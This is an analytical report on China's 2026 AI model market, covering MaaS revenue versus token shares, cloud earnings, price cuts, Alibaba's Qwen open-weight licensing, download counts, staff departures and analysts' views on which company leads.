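Low prices alone probably don't explain the difference between Volcano Engine's token share and its revenue share. If it had kept half the market's tokens in 2026 while earning 10.2% of the revenue, its average price would have been about a ninth of its competitors'. Its share of tokens may have fallen since 2025. The revenue ranking also covers only language models, so it leaves out ByteDance's video models, which sell at much higher prices per token.

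Alibaba's 46.6% probably includes sales of DeepSeek and other models it hosts, so Qwen's own share would be smaller. DeepSeek's absence from IDC's top six is odd, because at a quarter of the $1 billion annual revenue pace Liang later reported, it would have earned about CNY 840 million in half a year, or 8% of the market. IDC may be leaving out DeepSeek's sales abroad.

The broader AI cloud market was worth CNY 68.4 billion in 2025, of which Baidu had 8.2% and Huawei 7.9%, according to 新浪财经's *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元* (2026). Alibaba's share comes to about CNY 20 billion and ByteDance's to about CNY 10 billion. Alibaba led ByteDance here too, but by two to one instead of more than four to one.

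### What 180 trillion tokens a day includes

In June 2026, ByteDance said its Doubao models were handling 180 trillion tokens a day, 钛媒体 reported. IDC counted 2,858 trillion tokens for the whole Chinese MaaS market in the first half of the year, according to 金融界. At its June rate, ByteDance alone would pass that total in 16 days.

The whole market averaged only 16 trillion tokens a day, far below Doubao's 180 trillion. Doubao's use was growing quickly, so its average over the half-year was lower than 180 trillion, but growth can't explain a gap this large.

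The two figures must cover different things. IDC counts tokens in the MaaS market, while ByteDance's figure is a total for the Doubao models, which 钛媒体 doesn't break down. That total almost certainly includes tokens used by ByteDance's own products, such as the Doubao app, which would not count as sales to outside customers.

Revenue can be used to estimate roughly what share of its tokens ByteDance sells. The MaaS market earned CNY 10.63 billion in the half-year, or about CNY 3.72 per million tokens. At that price, selling all 180 trillion tokens a day would earn ByteDance CNY 244 billion a year. Its reported MaaS revenue target for 2026 is CNY 15 billion, equivalent to about 11 trillion tokens a day, or 6% of the total. The paid share could be several times higher if ByteDance charges well below the average, but most of Doubao's tokens would still be free or used by ByteDance itself.

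IDC's token count for the first half of 2026 is hard to reconcile with its forecast for the year. 钛媒体 cited an IDC forecast of about 40,000 trillion tokens for the Chinese MaaS market in 2026. The first-half count was only 7% of that, so the second half would have to be 13 times as large to meet the forecast. Either the forecast was far too high or it covers more than the half-year count does.

Tencent said WorkBuddy was using more than 100 trillion tokens a day, the most of any Chinese AI product, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). ByteDance's 180 trillion doesn't disprove this, because it covers a family of models and Tencent was comparing single products. Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng, was more cautious, saying "we believe" that WorkBuddy was the largest, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026).

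WorkBuddy has about 10 million daily users and processes roughly 10 million tokens per user per day. That is more than anyone reads or types, because agents repeatedly reread their earlier work. Token totals therefore favor companies with popular agents over those with popular chatbots.

### The latest cloud results

Financial results are more useful than token totals for judging the size of the companies' businesses. ByteDance and DeepSeek are private, so the table covers only Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Its figures are for the three months to September 2026 and come from Alibaba's quarterly results, 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026) and IT168.

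| Company | Business | Revenue, CNY billion | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | AI cloud and computing services | 60.97 | 53% |
| Baidu | AI cloud infrastructure | 8.2 | 94% |
| Tencent | Cloud services | not given | 35% |

Alibaba's figure includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI. Its revenue from AI-related products, which Global Times puts at CNY 17.92 billion, is a fairer comparison with Baidu's figure and is still more than twice as large. Baidu is growing faster from a much smaller base, but Alibaba's cloud business added about CNY 21 billion in a year, compared with about CNY 4 billion for Baidu's.

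Baidu also reported that outside customers' spending on tokens rose 1,159% from a year earlier, but without the amount in yuan it is hard to tell whether Baidu is catching up. Tencent reports its cloud business inside a division that also covers payments, so the size of the cloud business is unclear. Ma attributed the faster growth to WorkBuddy and to Tencent's decision to devote more of its computing power to selling model access and renting out chips.

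MaaS is still a small part of Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba's 46.6% share of the MaaS market was worth at most CNY 5 billion in the first half of 2026, when its cloud revenue was about CNY 90 billion. Much of the rest comes from renting out computers, including to companies that train their own models. 钛媒体 argued that AI start-ups such as Moonshot and Zhipu account for much of the growth in AI cloud spending, using money from their investors. As a Moonshot investor, Alibaba may be getting some of its own money back as revenue. If investors stopped funding start-ups, Alibaba's cloud sales could fall.

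Alibaba's AI apps are a much weaker business than its cloud. The division that contains the Qwen app, QwenWork and the model laboratories had revenue of CNY 4.44 billion, up 51%, according to the same quarterly results. SmartArena's *Alibaba zvýšila štvrťročné tržby o 10 %, cloud o 53 %* (2026) reported that the division's loss grew. The cloud division made an adjusted profit of 14.5% of revenue, 程 reported.

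Rivals are spending heavily to catch up. Alibaba's capital spending rose 60% to CNY 50.5 billion in the quarter, while Tencent's payments more than tripled from a year earlier to CNY 65.1 billion in the third quarter. ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026, according to 钛媒体. The full amount would average about CNY 117 billion a quarter, roughly as much as Alibaba and Tencent together.

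Alibaba also designs AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head and said in November that it was training its next Qwen model on them, Global Times reported. T-Head plans to start mass-producing its next chip, the V900, in early 2027.

### How price changes affect revenue and token counts

Chinese developers cut prices sharply in May and June 2026. DeepSeek and the phone and car maker Xiaomi went first. Xiaomi made one model 99% cheaper, as Jiang reported in *AI for less* (2026). Tencent then cut the price of one model by nearly 70%. ByteDance released a smaller video model at half the price of the standard version, and Alibaba offered 50% off Qwen3.7-Max during a shopping festival.

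A company that halves its price must sell twice as many tokens to earn the same revenue. It must sell 3.3 times as many after a 70% cut and 100 times as many after a 99% cut. A company can therefore report record token use while its revenue falls.

DeepSeek raised its prices in August and began charging more at busy times, Global Times reported. A seller that raises its price by half earns more unless customers use at least a third fewer tokens. Alibaba follows DeepSeek's prices, so it also earns more on each DeepSeek token whose price went up, without improving anything.

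Pricing by time of day can also change revenue while token use stays the same. A customer who moves a DeepSeek job from the afternoon to the night uses the same number of tokens but pays half as much. The seller may still benefit, because the move frees up chips for daytime customers who pay full price.

The price war hadn't reduced the average price by the middle of 2026. Model-as-a-service revenue was up 889% in the first half of the year and token use was up 432%, according to IDC figures reported by 金融界. Revenue per token therefore rose about 86%. Most of the price cuts came near the end of that period, and customers were also moving to more capable models and to video, both of which cost more.

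Token revenue also depends on how much of the text is cached. Tencent charges CNY 0.50 per million input tokens for its small Hy4 flash model but only CNY 0.02 if the text is cached, according to Global Times. At those prices, 100 trillion input tokens would cost CNY 50 million if none were cached and CNY 2 million if all were. WorkBuddy's actual bill also includes output tokens and other models, but a large share of its 100 trillion daily tokens is probably cached text, which brings in very little money.

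## Company decisions and analysts' judgements: open weights, hiring and who leads

Developers download Alibaba's Qwen models more than any other open-weight family, but Alibaba keeps its best model, Qwen4-Max, closed. In 2026 it lost the technical head of its model team and reorganised the team three times, but still released a new flagship every few months. Analysts who count downloads put Alibaba first in China, while those who look at paid use or model quality often name another company or say that no company leads.

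### Which models each company publishes

When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, Stan wrote that its weights stay closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. But only one earlier Max model had open weights.

Alibaba has long published the weights of its smaller models and sold its larger Max models only through its own services. Those closed models included Qwen2.5-Max, its hurried answer to DeepSeek in January 2025, and a Max model in 2024, according to 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. VentureBeat described Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, as proprietary. Qwen3.8-Max, in August, was the first Max model with open weights. People also use "flagship" for the best of Alibaba's open models, which probably explains the confusion about which models were open.

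The table shows the main releases since May 2026. The licence for Qwen3.8-27B comes from eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Month | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | May | closed | none |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | August | open, with fewer features | Qwen3.8-Max License |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | August | open | Apache 2.0 |
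| V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | September | open | MIT |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | November | closed | none |

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences both allow commercial use, but the Qwen3.8-Max licence is stricter. A company that sells model access or an AI work assistant needs Alibaba's permission if its group revenue exceeds $50 million over 12 months, 华尔街见闻 reported. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

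All of Alibaba's main rivals exceed the revenue limit. Baidu's AI cloud infrastructure alone brings in more than $1 billion a quarter. Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance therefore can't sell access to Qwen3.8-Max without Alibaba's consent, while Alibaba can sell DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash without needing permission.

Forkast called the licence a retreat from the Apache terms of earlier Qwen models. But Alibaba had not released open versions of earlier Max models, so it had become more open with models of this size.

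The open version of Qwen3.8-Max is also weaker than the one on Alibaba's cloud. It handles only text, always writes out its reasoning and takes about 262,000 tokens by default. The cloud version accepts images, can skip the reasoning and takes a million tokens. Running the open version at full size requires at least two servers with top-end Nvidia or AMD chips, so few small companies could run it on their own machines.

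Alibaba's other large rivals have been slower to publish models. Tencent sped up its open releases from May 2025, mainly for images, video and 3D, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). In November 2026 it released a compressed version of its small Hy4 flash model for desktop computers, TechNode reported. ByteDance has concentrated on its apps and published only selected models, including one for coding and one that interprets what is on a computer screen. Baidu's chief executive publicly argued against open source, but the company later released its Ernie 4.5 models.

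Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each published eight to nine times as many as before (Hugging Face, 2026). A company can raise its count by publishing many small models, so these numbers don't show that any of the three released the weights of its best models.

### Why Alibaba opened one Max model and closed the next

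In an internal memo on 5 March 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company would keep its open-source strategy, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). At the time, Alibaba was trying to work out how open models affected its sales of model access.

Alibaba soon released several closed models, which AI Central, a newsletter, linked to the company's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Qwen3.7-Max, also closed, followed in May. Alibaba then published Qwen3.8-Max in August, about two weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3 on similar terms. Pressure from Moonshot may explain the timing, though Alibaba hasn't said so.

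With Qwen4-Max, Alibaba promised only that smaller models from the same generation would be open. It gave no sizes or dates, and on 17 November Hugging Face had no Qwen4 weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). If Alibaba keeps the promise, it will return to its old practice of opening small models and keeping Max closed, which would still loosely fit Wu's pledge.

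The business case for openness is that free models bring in paying cloud customers. Outside developers test the models and report problems, which helps Alibaba improve the next version. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* explained that companies and universities build products on the models, and some later buy services from Alibaba Cloud. In *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, a source close to Alibaba Cloud told Lu (2026) that Alibaba expects models to become a kind of infrastructure and most of the money to come from computing power.

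Customers can run Alibaba's open models on computing power bought elsewhere. Any cloud company can host Qwen3.8-27B and keep all the revenue, just as Alibaba does with DeepSeek's models. In August, Alibaba responded by giving away the small model and restricting commercial hosting of the large one. Developers who start with the small model won't necessarily end up paying Alibaba as they grow, although eWeek argued that this was inevitable. The large model's licence exempts internal use and some specialised tools, and a growing company can switch to V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence.

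Keeping Qwen4-Max closed stops other companies from hosting it, but the advantage may be brief. Leading open models match the scores of closed ones after two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). If that lag applies to Qwen4-Max, an open rival could catch up by April 2027.

### Downloads

Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models from January to mid-August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* presented the gap between the two Qwen figures as a sign that Alibaba had overstated its lead.

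The two figures may in fact agree. Alibaba's is a running total across all platforms, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by a Chinese trade-promotion body. In early March, Lu put Qwen's total since 2023 at just over 1 billion. Adding that to the 2026 count gives about 3 billion. The sum counts the first weeks of 2026 twice, but the period covered could account for most of the gap. (Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, wrote that the 3 billion came in the past six months, which is probably a mistake.)

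Alibaba's claim about derivatives, the models that other people make by modifying Qwen, is harder to defend. The company said there were more than 300,000 in August, when Hugging Face counted 151,448. Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, 凤凰网 reported. Derivatives on other platforms could make up some of the difference.

By March 2026, DeepSeek had a little over 50 million downloads, about a twentieth of Qwen's total, according to Lu. DeepSeek has since released V4 and V4.1-Flash, so its total must be higher now.

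The twentyfold gap in downloads exaggerates Alibaba's lead over DeepSeek. Alibaba has published more than 460 models, and many of them run on an ordinary computer. DeepSeek's main models are too big for that, so most people use them over the internet, which doesn't count as a download. A developer may also download the same model many times, or download it once and never use it.

### Lin Junyang's resignation

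Lin Junyang had led Qwen's technical work since 2022. He submitted his resignation on 3 March 2026 and then announced it on X, Cheng reported. Wu approved it on 5 March. Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, the stage that teaches a trained model to follow instructions and reason, resigned on 4 March. Hui Binyuan, a researcher who worked on coding, had left in January, according to Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026).

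Lin gave no public reason, and most of the explanations come from unnamed people. One explanation is that he disagreed with a planned reorganisation. A person familiar with the matter told 36Kr, the Chinese outlet whose report Cheng adapted, that Lin had wanted the language, image, video and code teams to work more closely together. Alibaba instead planned to split Qwen into separate units for each training stage and model type, which left Lin with less to manage.

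An insider told Lu that the cause was internal competition. Alibaba had Lin and Steven Hoi, another senior AI scientist, compete on the same project. The insider said Lin was winning, because Hoi's results were disappointing and Lin's team had just delivered Qwen3.5. But Alibaba had also hired Zhou Hao from Google DeepMind, and the insider expected him to compete too. Both explanations could be true, since either change would have reduced Lin's authority.

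Employees also complained about resources at a staff meeting on 4 March, asking why outside customers could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while its own researchers ran short. Zhou Jingren, then the cloud division's technology chief, acknowledged that the team had long worked with limited resources. Qwen's core team had just over 100 people, and the wider laboratory a few hundred, compared with nearly 2,000 in ByteDance's model team, Seed.

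Alibaba's managers told the meeting that they were expanding the Qwen team and admitted that they had explained the changes poorly. The next day the company denied a mass departure. It also said it had never given the model team commercial targets such as daily users, according to 钛媒体's *林俊旸出走三个月后，阿里用Token Foundry结束了英雄时代*. The column took the denial as evidence that commercial pressure was the real problem, but this is a guess, because Alibaba would have had reason to deny the story whether or not it was true.

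### Token Foundry and the new Qwen leadership

Alibaba reorganised its AI business three times in the three months after Lin left. On 16 March, Wu brought five AI units together in a group under his control. On 8 April, Alibaba turned the laboratory that develops Qwen into a full division. On 8 June, it merged that division with a laboratory for AI products to form Token Foundry, which reports directly to Wu.

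Zhou Jingren, Lin's former boss, became chief scientist and moved to a new research institute. Alibaba described the post as its highest technical honour. 钛媒体's columnist saw the move as another step away from product decisions, because Zhou had changed jobs at each stage of the reorganisation.

In September Alibaba put Liu Dayiheng in charge of the Qwen language models, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. Liu had questioned senior managers on behalf of staff at the meeting in March. By June he was already running pre-training, post-training and coding, so the appointment probably made an existing arrangement official.

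One investor told 36Kr that losing Lin's group could delay Qwen by six months to a year. The release dates show no such delay. After Lin left, Alibaba launched Qwen3.7-Max in May, Qwen3.8-Max in August and Qwen4-Max in November, though it might have moved faster if he had stayed.

In November an online publisher claimed that Zhou Hao, who now runs post-training, had left as well. Alibaba's Qwen team denied it on 27 November and said it would sue, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). The article had also used the wrong Chinese character in Zhou's name. The March denial concerned a "mass departure", which is open to interpretation. This one is easier to trust because it concerns only whether one person still works at Alibaba.

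### Hiring between the companies

ByteDance has lost many more researchers than Alibaba, at least in publicly known departures. Nearly 70 technical specialists left its Seed team in a year and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Among those who joined Tencent was Feng Jiashi, who led ByteDance's research on vision models and now heads a team working on models that combine text with images and other media. A smaller group went to Alibaba.

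ChinaTechNews took the total from the outlet Tech Planet, which took it from Jiemian News. The number dates from early June at the latest, when 钛媒体 also reported it, so it probably leaves out anyone who has left since then.

Seventy people would be about 3.5% of a team of 2,000. The three people who left Qwen's core team of about 100 were a similar share, but they included the team's leader and its head of post-training. ByteDance had more people to fill the gaps.

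Tencent has gained the most from departures from ByteDance. In July it merged its language and multimodal teams under its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. But Tencent has trouble keeping people too. Pang Tianyu, a chief research scientist for its Hunyuan models, resigned in November after less than nine months, and a former head of its multimodal department was also leaving. Baidu lost a vice-president in October and, soon afterwards, the head of post-training for Ernie.

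DeepSeek's research team seems to be the most stable of the five. Allen, a recruiter at Bosi Talent, told Tech Planet that the company's core researchers rarely leave. Recruiters also said a senior DeepSeek researcher would expect more than CNY 20 million ($2.78 million) a year to consider moving. Recruiters usually earn more when salaries rise, so they have some reason to quote high figures.

These moves are weak evidence so far of which company will have the best model. Lin now runs a start-up, Pragmatik Labs, and Alibaba's latest flagship scores higher than the ones released soon after he left. Researchers who joined Tencent this year may not have had time to affect Hy4.

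### Who analysts think is ahead

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, puts Alibaba first by adoption. In early 2026, he wrote in *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that it looked impossible for anyone to overtake Qwen that year. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models by downloads, derivatives, performance and share of use, and found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in the summer of 2025. Their project campaigns for more American open models, so they have a reason to emphasise China's strength, but the later Hugging Face counts support Lambert's prediction about Qwen.

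Hugging Face's researchers reached a similar view of Qwen in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026). They measured likes and derivatives on the company's website, and 凤凰网 reported that Qwen led on derivatives. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models, and its data leaves out closed ones such as Qwen4-Max.

Lu, a reporter at Yicai, was more sceptical in March. In one week in February, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay to use models from many companies, included ones from MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, but none from Alibaba. Lu concluded that Alibaba's popularity with developers hadn't turned into actual use. But OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who buy directly from Alibaba Cloud, and those customers matter most to Alibaba.

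Lu also cited IDC figures for the first half of 2025 that gave ByteDance's Volcano Engine 49.2% of the AI cloud market and Alibaba 27%. These figures are probably based on tokens, since ByteDance's share is almost identical to its share of tokens for the whole of 2025. Alibaba led ByteDance two to one by revenue that year.

Moonshot also has supporters. In July, Yang Aili and colleagues at the Chinese brokerage 中信建投 judged that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached the top tier worldwide and compared its arrival to DeepSeek's breakthrough, according to a headline on 华尔街见闻. They were judging the model, not the whole business. Brokerages also earn fees when investors trade technology shares, so they benefit from excitement about a new model.

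Yao Shunyu, who is in charge of Tencent's models, argued in June that AI methods are now mature and that finding problems worth solving is now the harder part, 钛媒体 reported. If he is right, WorkBuddy's success should count for more than Hy4's modest test scores, though Yao has an interest in making this argument because of his role.

In the Fortune commentary *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) argued that dozens of Chinese companies can build competitive models and that different ones will lead in different fields, as ByteDance does in video. His best examples are newcomers. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and reached OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. Xiaomi started its model series in 2025 and within a year accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter.

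The OpenRouter rankings partly support Gul. By July the top six models all came from Chinese developers. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* lists Tencent and Xiaomi among the makers, but not Moonshot or Alibaba. But DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu appeared in both February and July, so the turnover was far from complete. Gul's argument fits downloads least well. Qwen has had more derivatives than any other model family since mid-2025, and neither Kimi K3 nor the loss of Lin's team has changed that.
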